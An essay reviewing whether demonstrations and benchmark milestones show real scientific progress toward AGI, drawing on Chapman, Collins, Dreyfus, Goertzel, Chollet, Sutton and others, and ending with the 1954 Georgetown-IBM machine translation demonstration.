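# Scientific progress and demonstration-driven milestones in AGI research

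## What counts as scientific progress and what a demonstration shows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build one, and the public follows their work mostly through milestones, which are announced achievements that people treat as steps toward AGI. A milestone may be a product launch, the solution of a famous mathematical problem, or a record on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare systems.

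Scientific progress is a gain in tested, general and explanatory knowledge. A field makes progress when people learn why a method works, when it fails and what else it will do. A milestone can produce such knowledge, but it doesn't have to. Some researchers think the pursuit of visible results has drawn AGI research away from the slower task of explaining why methods work. Others think a young field needs visible results to learn anything, and that these results attract the funding for other research. Both groups sometimes use the word "progress" without specifying whether they mean explanatory knowledge or visible results.

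### Four things a research group can produce

In a hypothetical example, a small laboratory has a program that transcribes handwritten letters from archives. The program gets 91% of the words right on a public benchmark of 2,000 pages.

One researcher suspects that the program relies on the rest of the sentence when the handwriting is bad. She has a clerk copy out some of the letters twice, once as written and once with the words shuffled. Accuracy stays at 91% on the first set and falls to 70% on the second. The laboratory now has an explanation tested by experiment, and it implies that the program should also do badly on ledgers, passenger lists and anything else where the neighbouring words give little help. The program hasn't changed, so its score is the same and the archivists who use it get the same transcripts as before.

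Her colleague raises the benchmark accuracy to 94% by running the program five times on each page with slightly different settings and keeping whichever word comes up most often. He has no idea why the runs disagree. The archives won't pay for five runs, so their version doesn't change.

The director wants a demonstration, which its makers arrange to persuade an audience that a system can do a particular thing. She tries the program on 40 letters, picks one by a famous poet that it happens to read perfectly, and puts it on a big screen. The audience loves it, but the program hasn't changed since last month.

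Meanwhile, an engineer adds a button for correcting a line and a queue that runs overnight on cheap computers, so the archivists get through their boxes in half the time. The product is more useful, but the program's score is the same and nobody has learned anything new about how it reads.

In real laboratories, these outputs contribute to one another. For example, the 94% might win the grant that pays for the next experiment. But an archivist with a box of ledgers can learn what to expect only from the shuffled letters, unless the benchmark contains ledgers. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes benchmarks as proxies for real-world performance, which researchers need because they can't test a system on every possible input. A proxy is only as good as its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after.

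### Chapman's six standards

Part of the trouble is that researchers have never settled what sort of field AI is. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, a 2018 essay on his site Meaningness, former AI researcher David Chapman argued that AI borrows its standards from at least six other fields: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle.

Science succeeds when it finds new truths or broader explanations that are interesting. Engineering succeeds when it solves a well-understood practical problem with well-understood methods, within stated limits of cost, safety and durability. Mathematicians want proofs, but Chapman warns that a correct proof can be useless to AI. A theorem may guarantee that an algorithm eventually reaches the right answer, but the guarantee doesn't help if 10<sup>100</sup> processors would still be far from that answer after a trillion years.

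Many of AI's best questions come from philosophy, such as how a physical thing can have beliefs about anything. Chapman thinks AI also got a bad habit from philosophy, building programs to prove an intuition right instead of testing it. Design is suited to vague problems such as translation. Nobody can say what the best English translation of a Chinese sentence is, so researchers build prototypes until they have one that people like and can use. Spectacle is judged by its drama, story and excitement, and above all by whether the audience acts afterward.

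Work can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A higher benchmark score may be good engineering if people want that exact problem solved. Chapman counts it as science only when researchers know what caused the improvement, which would require testing many variants of the program on many variants of the task, as well as other kinds of program. He complained that AI papers commonly reported what percentage a type of system got right on a task without testing a hypothesis.

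That complaint is eight years old, and part of it is out of date. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, points to scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a neural network's error at the end of training to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. They hold across many orders of magnitude, and laboratories use them to forecast the final error before paying for a large training run. This is tested and fairly general knowledge, and it came from a field focused on performance. But scaling laws don't explain why the curve has the shape it does, and Nguyen's overall verdict is close to Chapman's. He finds that performance has advanced faster than explanation, and that nobody can reliably specify in advance the conditions under which a network will handle unfamiliar inputs.

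Chapman's most useful example of spectacle is a 1950s television advertisement for a "fully automatic dishwasher", seen by someone who doesn't know what one is. A woman grimaces at a pile of dirty dishes, then the scene changes and she smiles at clean ones. A reasonable viewer might conclude that the machine is a robot with two arms that stands at the sink, and that such a robot could surely vacuum the floor and make the bed as well.

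Everything in the advertisement is true, and the machine may even get glasses shinier than a person can. But it is a box that sprays hot water, and the viewer, who never saw the inside, has guessed wrongly about every other chore. The film also leaves out the step that would be hardest for a robot, picking up greasy, irregularly placed dishes, because a person does it. What a viewer can infer from a demonstration depends on how the machine works, which a demonstration seldom shows. The makers can fool themselves too, as Terry Winograd came to believe he had with SHRDLU, his 1970 language program.

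Chapman thinks it natural and legitimate for researchers to want to amaze people, and he grants that a good demonstration can change minds in minutes where a technical paper would take far longer. He also demands that researchers go beyond factual honesty and take care over what the audience will wrongly infer. That is a lot to ask of someone with a product to launch, but it is the right standard, since the dishwasher's viewer was misled by a wrong inference rather than a false statement.

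### Experiment and display

The sociologist Harry Collins made a similar point in 1988 about a case outside computing. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, and the public was uneasy about it. On 17 July 1984 the board crashed a diesel train into one of the flasks at 100 miles an hour. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, recount that millions watched on television, and that the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that anyone this did not convince was "not going to be convinced by anything". According to the board's brochure for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the board staged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel.

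Collins distinguishes an experiment, whose outcome is in doubt, from a display, whose outcome the organisers have arranged. A display shows skill, as a concert does. The audience does not see the failed rehearsals or the judgement calls, which a critic would attack in a disputed experiment. The audience also generalises from a single case, concluding that flasks are safe because this one survived this crash. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch concluded that what the crash showed about safety was less clear than it appeared.

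The board had done real research. The crash came at the end of a four-year, £4 million programme that included more than a hundred tests on components, models and other pieces. Most of what engineers learned about flasks presumably came from those tests. A display can therefore rest on sound science, but viewers cannot tell from the display whether it does.

The physicists Berry and Popescu (2023) draw a related distinction in *Discovery experiments and demonstration experiments*, treating the two kinds as philosophically very different. They give the telescope as an example of an instrument that opens a previously inaccessible realm to discovery. In AI, the distinction is often blurred. When programmers stage a chess match between their program and a champion, they are giving a demonstration, but the match is also partly an experiment because the program can lose. The result shows whether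 the program can win, but not why it wins or whether it can do anything else.

### Why AGI makes this harder

Everyone at least agreed on what would count as a nuclear flask failing, but AGI has no such agreed standard because people who use the term disagree about what it means.

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The term caught on among researchers who felt that their colleagues were too focused on single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). So it began partly as a protest against impressive results that did not generalise.

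One family of definitions keeps to that idea and measures breadth. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose to test AI systems on private tasks for each faculty and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty. The proposal is more a plan than a usable test, because the team finds large gaps in existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

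OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition once had large financial consequences, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse when AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces later changes to this arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent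 of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder, a trade publication, reported that the AGI clause was gone.

A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Software that only writes advertisements might earn a company $100 billion, and a machine with every human faculty might lose money. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra. Musser asked several researchers about this in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, whose book popularized the term early on, finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further two years earlier,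 arguing in Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or people, in which case no milestone is a step toward it.

Collins and Pinch describe the experimenter's regress, a problem in which nobody can be sure that a test was a proper one until they know what result it should have given. The problem is especially bad in AGI research. When a system passes a proposed test and still makes silly mistakes, one observer concludes that the machine is intelligent in an unfamiliar way, and another that the test was poor. People count milestones because they have no agreed measure.

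Google DeepMind's framework, OpenAI's charter and the reported profit threshold all define AGI by what a machine accomplishes rather than how. Burnell and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, to avoid favouring one way of building systems over another, and it is sensible for a measure of progress. But it also means that a laboratory could reach AGI by any of these definitions and understand its own machine no better than before.

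### Putting the question so that evidence can answer it

"The pursuit of visible results diverts AGI research from sound methods" is too loose to check as it stands.

Critics argue that pursuing demonstrations diverts AGI research from other work. The clearest candidate is work that yields tested explanations: controlled comparisons, repeated experiments, published failures, and ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Critics sometimes mean instead that the field neglects promising alternative designs. That is a separate charge and needs separate evidence, because a laboratory can study any design carefully or carelessly, whether or not it is fashionable.

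It is hard to tell whether demonstrations divert research away from explanation. Suppose that explanatory papers fall from 30% of a field to 20% while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 3,000. Their share has dropped by a third, but their number has doubled from 300 to 600. Whether this counts as diversion depends on what would have happened without the demonstrations. If they brought in the money for the growth, there might otherwise have been only 300 explanatory papers a year. If the money would have come anyway, a 30% share would have produced 900, so the field has lost 300 a year. We can't observe what would have happened, so the best available comparisons are between periods, between neighbouring fields, or between groups under stronger and weaker pressure to show results.

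The two camps predict different things. If the critics are right, careful work should be scarcer where the rewards for records are largest, and researchers should be able to name projects they dropped for something easier to demonstrate. If the defenders are right, explanation should tend to follow milestones, as researchers use the money that demonstrations attract to study systems that have done something worth explaining. Both camps could be partly right, in different laboratories. Some evidence bears on the quality of research but not on whether demonstrations divert researchers from careful work. When a reported gain shrinks on re-testing, for instance, the original experiment was weak, but it might have been just as weak without any pressure to produce a demonstration.

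## Theoretical arguments for and against visible steps toward AGI

Critics of demonstration-driven research have reasons to expect it to go wrong even when the researchers are honest and their machines work. These reasons concern how a visible step relates to a goal nobody has reached. Each also rests on an assumption about what AGI is like, which may be false.

### The first-step fallacy

The oldest argument comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began attacking AI research in 1965. He took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey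 to climb a tree made progress toward reaching the moon.

Dreyfus attacked the following argument. A machine does a task that requires intelligence in people. No earlier machine could do it, and a machine with general intelligence could, so the new machine is closer to general intelligence. This conclusion follows only if whatever let the machine do this task will also help with the other tasks general intelligence requires. A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch, but its climbing skill is no use above the treetop.

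Mitchell collects cases where people left that premise out. Admirers hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, in similar terms. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, explain why neither led to much further progress. Deep Blue couldn't apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Moving Watson to insurance or call centres would have taken so much rebuilding that they compared it to performing brain surgery on a person who has to learn a new kind of task.

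Mitchell's third example, in 2021, was GPT-3, a language generator from OpenAI that someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". The same phrase was wrong about Deep Blue, but it looks defensible for GPT-3, because users could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it in ordinary English, and its descendants are the systems people now argue about when they ask whether AGI has arrived. Dreyfus's logic still holds, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It rules out treating a system's success alone as enough evidence that the system is a step toward AGI.

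How strongly a demonstration suggests progress toward AGI depends on how likely a dead end would be to produce the same result. Suppose an observer gives a line of research a 20% chance of leading to AGI, and an 80% chance of producing a certain impressive demonstration if it does. If a dead end would produce the same demonstration 60% of the time, seeing it should raise the observer's estimate from 20% to only 25%. If a dead end would produce it only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 67%. The audience therefore needs to know how easily a dead end could have produced the demonstration, but its makers have little reason to find out.

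In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark showed that they could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity when it was given the places' names. Some people concluded that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested whether such a result is evidence of understanding. They mixed noisy coordinates for places in ten football-playing countries with many random numbers and fed everything into a small, untrained neural network with random settings. The same simple kind of predictor recovered a rough world map from the network's activity. Such a network understands nothing, so a recoverable map can't by itself be a sign of understanding.

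The comparison is a little unfair because their network received the coordinates as input, though in garbled form, while the language model had to learn them from text. But this is the right sort of check, and it takes few resources.

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is an early and furious reply to Dreyfus by the mathematician Seymour Papert. Much of it concerns Dreyfus's competence, but it also challenges his claim that AI had stagnated after some early success. Papert asked how Dreyfus was measuring progress. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, whereas none of the engineers then working on supersonic airliners could have built an aeroplane alone. An onlooker who judges each researcher by the finished machine will therefore see stagnation just when a field matures and turns to specialised problems. Papert was defending AI, and he objected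 that its critic paid too much attention to visible results.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and 1960s, without asking whether one with a million times the capacity might do better. Papert turned out to be right. In 1965 Dreyfus put the translation of natural language in a class of tasks that he thought no digital computer could do, and digital computers now do it routinely. But they do it by learning from enormous amounts of text and owe very little to the hand-written rules of the programs he was criticising, so Dreyfus was mostly right that the approach behind those programs would not succeed.

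### A system that loses every test until it is nearly finished

Dreyfus thought that visible steps might not lead to AGI. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) proposed that real progress toward AGI might be invisible. Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI out of several interacting parts, such as different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning.

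One argument starts from cognitive synergy, the idea that human-level intelligence depends on many components working together. A hypothetical system that needs ten components would match a person with all ten in place, be badly impaired with eight, and be able to do hardly anything with six or seven.

They then suppose, more strongly, that for any given task someone can build a program that is much simpler than six of those ten parts and does the task better. They find this plausible because a component that must cooperate with nine others needs more flexibility than one with a single job, and so takes more work to build. That matched their experience at OpenCog. They call the combined suppositions "tricky cognitive synergy", and if they hold, a narrow program will beat a half-built AGI at every intermediate test anyone can think of.

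An invented curve shows how bad this could get. Suppose a general system's ability is (*k*/10)<sup>5</sup>, where *k* is how many of its ten parts are working. Its ability is 0.08 with six parts and 0.33 with eight, both below that of a narrow program with an ability of 0.4. A funder who compared the two projects after each new part would prefer the narrow one the first eight times, and might stop funding the general system before it reached 0.59 with the ninth part and 1 with the tenth.

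The theory would explain why AGI researchers disagree about which tests require general intelligence. In one test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must walk into an average American house and make coffee. In another, it must watch a story and answer questions about what happened. Goertzel and Wigmore report that, for each such test, some researchers are sure that only a nearly general system could pass, while others are sure that a specialised trick would be enough. The only way to settle the disagreement is for many people to try hard to pass the test over a long time.

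The obvious objection is that this argument excuses any failure. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated it and insisted that they would love to have a good test and impressive results. But they led an AGI project, so they had an interest in concluding, as they did, that researchers needn't worry much about producing impressive results along the way.

The calculation used for the first-step fallacy also applies here. On their theory, a team with six of the right ten parts has nothing to show, and neither does a team with a hopeless design. If the two are equally likely to fail a test, a project with a 2% chance of success before failing it still has a 2% chance afterward. So if the theory is true, poor results are no reason to write a project off or to have confidence in it. There are also far more hopeless designs than good ones.

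OpenCog's 2011 roadmap put human-level AGI roughly a decade away, and the decade passed without it. Goertzel has pointed to a lack of funding, which may well be a large part of the explanation, since OpenCog always had far less money than the big laboratories. But if synergy explains the missing intermediate results and funding explains the missing final one, it's hard to say what outcome would have counted against the design. It also seems odd to publish a dated roadmap for a process whose stages nobody can recognise.

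In the discussion under the post, Goertzel said that people who accept a particular theory of AGI can use it to measure progress by looking at how a system's internal parts work. He thinks the difficulty lies in judging progress from accomplishments alone. When another researcher, Richard Loosemore, suggested judging a system by how it learned its skills, Goertzel answered that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the program reveal it gradually.

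He thought a fair outside test might still be possible. It would use many very different tasks that no competitor had seen in advance, and judges would watch the systems learn them. He made the falsifiable prediction that most AGI programs would do very poorly on this test until they reached a critical level of completeness, and then improve suddenly.

The following year, Goertzel, Adams and ten other researchers published a roadmap that placed seven test scenarios along the course of a child's mental development. It repeated a warning that a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) still thought it fairly easy to say what achieving AGI would look like (a robot that graduates from university, for instance) but "controversial and problematic" to measure progress toward it.

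### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then at Google, offered an explanation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) for why a narrow program can succeed at so many tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his claim that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data whether or not the system can reason in any general way.

Chollet attributes a system's skill at a task to the knowledge its makers built in, the experience it got from data, and its own ability to generalize from these to situations it hasn't met. With unlimited built-in knowledge and data, a developer can reach any score on a fixed task even if the system lacks that ability. For example, a program that has stored every question and answer in an exam gets full marks but is useless on a new exam. A score therefore means little unless one knows how much knowledge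 and experience went into it, so Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills from a given amount of both. His benchmark, ARC, consists of visual puzzles that each have their own rule and only a few worked examples.

Developers can also produce high test scores without noticing that a system lacks the ability being tested. Mitchell describes "shortcut learning", in which a network picks up statistical patterns that happen to give the right answers on a test. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell thinks the benchmarks' names were partly to blame. She recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised researchers who label the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to call it "G0034"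 instead and see if anyone is still convinced that it understands.

Peter Voss, who runs the AI company AIGO.ai, and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović use Chollet's distinction to criticize research practice in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). They separate "external" intelligence, which belongs to the programmer, from "internal" intelligence, which belongs to the system. They describe a Narrow AI trap, the temptation to use external intelligence to get a quick result when the aim was to build internal intelligence. To show as much progress as possible in as little time as possible, a team's members work out a clever solution to the benchmark themselves, and the machine carries it out. Voss and Jovanović think that even people who sincerely want AGI fall into this trap without strict discipline.

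Some researchers have tried to design tests that are harder to do well on through task-specific engineering or more data alone. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, object that competitions such as driverless car races reward "design to the test". They would grade a system by how much variety it can handle in lighting, distances, time limits and surroundings, and would count a move from a simulated world to the real one as an advance. They hoped that nobody could progress on such a scale without some theoretical progress. That hope is sensible, but a developer can also make a system handle more variety by collecting more varied data.

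Chollet's argument shows that a high score isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, but not that skill gained from extensive training data or built-in knowledge is worth little. OpenAI's economic definition of AGI doesn't depend on how a machine acquired its ability. Some skills are also harder than others to gain from more data. No training set contains the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so a machine that solves one has at least not copied the answer from its training data.

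### Moving closer to the goal and getting stuck

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that rewarding visible progress toward an objective at every step can keep a search from ever reaching it. They study evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. The best candidates are usually defined as those closest to the objective.

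Their everyday example is the woven tube that traps a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart, the most direct way to escape, tightens the tube. Escaping requires first pushing the fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. A rule that rewards every outward movement will never find this solution. They call such a problem deceptive, and they suspect that deception gets worse as goals get more ambitious.

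To test the idea, they evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In one version, the program copied the networks whose robots finished nearest to the goal. In the other, it ignored the goal and copied networks whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had ended up. The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal but separated from it by a wall.

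In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, rewarding novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in only 3. Picking networks at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness did no better than random selection. Under the closeness reward, a robot that drove into the dead end beside the goal scored well and filled the next generation with its offspring, while robots that set off on the real route, which first led away from the goal, died out. In a second task, rewarding novelty also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked further.

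Lehman and Stanley's maze result may not apply to AGI research. They built the maze to be deceptive, and it is disputed whether AGI research is deceptive in the same way, with laboratories crowding into the dead end that has the best benchmark scores. In an easier maze both methods worked, although rewarding closeness took longer. The deceptive maze also had an outer wall, which limited how many wrong places a robot could explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the wall so that the robots could wander off, novelty search succeeded almost as rarely as rewarding closeness. Research looks much more like the open maze, because there is no limit to the number of new and useless things a laboratory can do. A computer can also try many thousands of robots overnight, whereas a large AI system takes months to train.

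Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is "not a panacea". The usual remedy for deception is a series of graded tasks that guides the search along the right route, like the childhood milestones that Adams and colleagues propose. This works when the designers know the stepping stones, but for very ambitious goals they may have no way of knowing them in advance.

A leaderboard rewards closeness to a fixed goal, as the failed version of the maze search did. But a demonstration of something no machine has done before is new behaviour, which novelty search would have kept. If the analogy holds at all, the maze result is a stronger argument against chasing the top score on an established benchmark than against demonstrations.

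### Rewards for the part of the work that shows

Researchers also have careers and budgets to think about. Voss and Jovanović say that academics are rewarded for publishing, and companies for impressive demos or for beating people at some game, which brings in the next round of funding. Altmeyer and colleagues say that a culture of racing toward "Big Outcome Statements" discourages thorough work on problems. These are assertions by people in the field, and neither paper measures the effect, though economists explained long ago why one might expect it.

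In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker whose employer can measure some tasks better than others. Their best-known example is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, strong rewards for the more measurable ones draw effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to pay a flat salary.

In a small version of the model, a researcher has ten hours a week. She spends *d* hours on work that shows in a demonstration and *u* hours on understanding, so *d* + *u* = 10. Her reward is *a*√*d* + *b*√*u*, where *a* and *b* represent how generously her employer rewards each kind of work. Because of the square roots, each additional hour on a task adds less reward than the one before.

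She does best when one more hour would earn her the same on either task. One more hour on the demonstration brings in about *a*/(2√*d*), and one more on understanding about *b*/(2√*u*). Setting these equal gives *d*/*u* = (*a*/*b*)<sup>2</sup>. With equal rewards she spends five hours on each. If visible work pays three times as well, she spends nine hours on it and one on understanding. She needn't be cynical or even aware of it, and the imbalance in her hours is much larger than the imbalance in her pay. (The squaring comes from the choice of square roots, and other curves would give other numbers.)

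If only the hours in *u* yield understanding, and they yield √*u* of it, then tripling the reward for visible work cuts her output of understanding from 2.24 to 1, a loss of more than half. Visible work taught nothing to the man who raised his transcription program's score without asking why its runs disagreed, but building a demonstration often teaches people something. If visible work yields understanding at half the rate of the other kind, the total falls from 3.35 to 2.5, or by a quarter. If the two rates are equal, it falls from 4.47 to 4, or by about a tenth. The whole dispute could be described as a disagreement about the rate at which visible work yields understanding.

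The model also leaves out any growth in the field that demonstrations bring. If everyone spends nine hours in ten on visible work, the field needs five times as many researchers to get back to the old number of hours on understanding. AI is one of the few fields where growth that large is conceivable.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think the goal itself is a problem, as well as the incentives. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", where people use the same word for different goals and assume they agree. Another is the "goal lottery", where money, circumstance or luck determines what a field pursues, regardless of merit. They count the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example, since high scores bring reputation and money but are a poor guide to how a system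 performs in actual use. They are sceptical even of ARC, because a benchmark meant to fix this problem can become another record to beat and attract more press coverage.

A vague goal also leads to vague experiments. If researchers don't say what they are testing, or what result would have counted as failure, they can present nearly any outcome as a step forward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and involving a wider range of people and disciplines in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out that better definitions of AGI would fix these problems. But they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it could give the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals.

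Their example of a goal lottery is the decades in which most AI researchers neglected neural networks for reasons that turned out to be bad. The example supports their argument, but it also supports shared benchmarks. The neglect ended largely because a neural network set a record on an image recognition benchmark in 2012, a result that people who had dismissed neural networks could not explain away. A field with many goals and no common benchmark might have gone on ignoring them.

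### Why build first and explain later

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought researchers would need working machines before they could develop a theory of why such machines work. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in a review of Dreyfus, he wrote that researchers "might first need experience with working intelligent systems", built with makeshift mechanisms if necessary, before they could design more economical ones.

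Working machines also provide tests of theories, including those of critics. Papert described it as public knowledge that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of Dreyfus's papers on the weakness of computers was in press. One game is only weak evidence that chess programs lead to general intelligence, but a single success is enough to refute the claim that no machine can perform a given task. Armchair arguments about intelligence have produced many such claims.

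The most influential defence of letting performance guide research is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (methods by which programs learn from trial and reward). *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which make use of more computing power eventually win by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who want an improvement within one project build in what they know about the problem. This helps for a while, but then someone with a cruder method and a much bigger computer overtakes them. Sutton saw this happen in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advised researchers to build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or minds, instead of building in their own.

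Sutton and the critics agree on more than either side tends to notice. He warns against quick, hand-made gains, which are very close to what Voss and Jovanović call the Narrow AI trap. But they propose opposite remedies. Voss and Jovanović want AGI projects to start with an explicit theory of cognition and build a system that has the dozen abilities they list as required. Sutton thinks researchers who start from theories of the mind keep being outperformed.

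He also based this broad claim about which methods work on decades of public results, including chess matches and error rates on shared tests. Without those results, no one could have shown that the general methods were winning, and those who preferred elegant theories would have had no reason to give them up.

The lesson has limits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks, for example, worked as well as they did partly because people had designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asks how wide the range of problems is on which more computing wins, and what researchers should do when they reach its limit. Sutton's examples all have clear scores, and the lesson may hold less well where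 nobody can say what a good result is. The lesson also doesn't explain why the methods that work do so.

Large language models are the best evidence that Sutton's advice was sound, and they are a serious problem for tricky cognitive synergy. On the invented curve, a system with 60% of what it needs has less than 10% of full ability. Early language models lacked many human abilities but were still useful for many things. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that researchers testing GPT-4 in 2023 found it could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. That same year, Voss and Jovanović wrote that early AGI systems would "by definition do very poorly" on existing benchmarks and professional examinations, so either language models aren't early AGI systems or that definition was wrong.

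Goertzel could argue that language models are not on the path to AGI. His *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) listed a limited capacity for complex, multi-step reasoning among their weaknesses, and considered using them as components of a broader AGI design. Later models can reason through far longer problems, so this weakness is now a poor reason to exclude them from the path. Something else may still be missing, and the last stretch may prove as tricky as he and Wigmore feared. But broad ability grew gradually, with each generation of models somewhat better at many things at once, and their theory gives no reason to expect that.

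The difference may lie in how people build the two kinds of system. OpenCog's programmers made separate components and then had to get them to work together. Training a language model adjusts the whole network at once, so any parts that form inside it have to work with the others from the start. Even Voss and Jovanović, who favour designs of OpenCog's general type, complain that most of these are "far too modular". Tricky synergy could explain why AI systems assembled from separate parts have so often disappointed, without being true of general intelligence.

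## Historical cases: demonstrations and what became of them, 1954 to 2020

Nobody can yet tell whether this year's milestones are steps toward AGI, but we can check what later researchers and engineers kept using from older demonstrations.

### Russian by machine

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." IBM had built the system with Georgetown University. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, believed that machine translation needed a practical demonstration. In a front-page New York Times article, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) reported that the system had only 250 words but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to how many it could store. Dostert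 predicted that machines might be translating texts on important subjects in several languages within five years, perhaps three.

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructs how the program worked. Its dictionary gave each Russian stem or ending at most two English equivalents, along with numerical codes. One code selected one of six rules, and that rule checked neighbouring items for other codes. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", and its code triggered a rule that selected "angle" if the next item was the ending *-a*. The ending then triggered another rule, which produced "of" and moved it in front of the noun. No rule could choose between more than two translations, and the program had no representation of nouns, verbs or clauses.

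The Georgetown team chose sentences to suit these rules. Most of the 60 or so came from organic chemistry and varied a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". None were questions or negatives, and none had more than one clause. The journalists were most impressed by the 20 or so sentences on other subjects. Hutchins finds that the team had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for these, so that part of the program could not be extended. The program did run, though, and with a bigger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns.

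The reporter Neil Macdonald called the 1954 demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" flight, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The comparison was sensible but generous, because later aeroplanes kept the Wrights' basic method of control, whereas the Georgetown group abandoned the 1954 coding after studying it for a few months.

For two years after the demonstration, no American agency funded further work at Georgetown. Soviet researchers had read about the demonstration, and by early 1956 they had a prototype with a similar design. In June 1956, apparently because of the Soviet interest, the National Science Foundation gave Georgetown a grant, using money from the CIA.

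Ten years after the demonstration, the agencies funding machine translation set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories to assess the results. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none would do so soon. In one study, people reading raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the machine's output cost Georgetown more than ordinary translation, and there was no shortage of translators.

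ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems that had translated the same Russian article about space biology. The system based on Georgetown's later work translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee then printed a dozen sentences from 1954 and pointed out that they were more readable.

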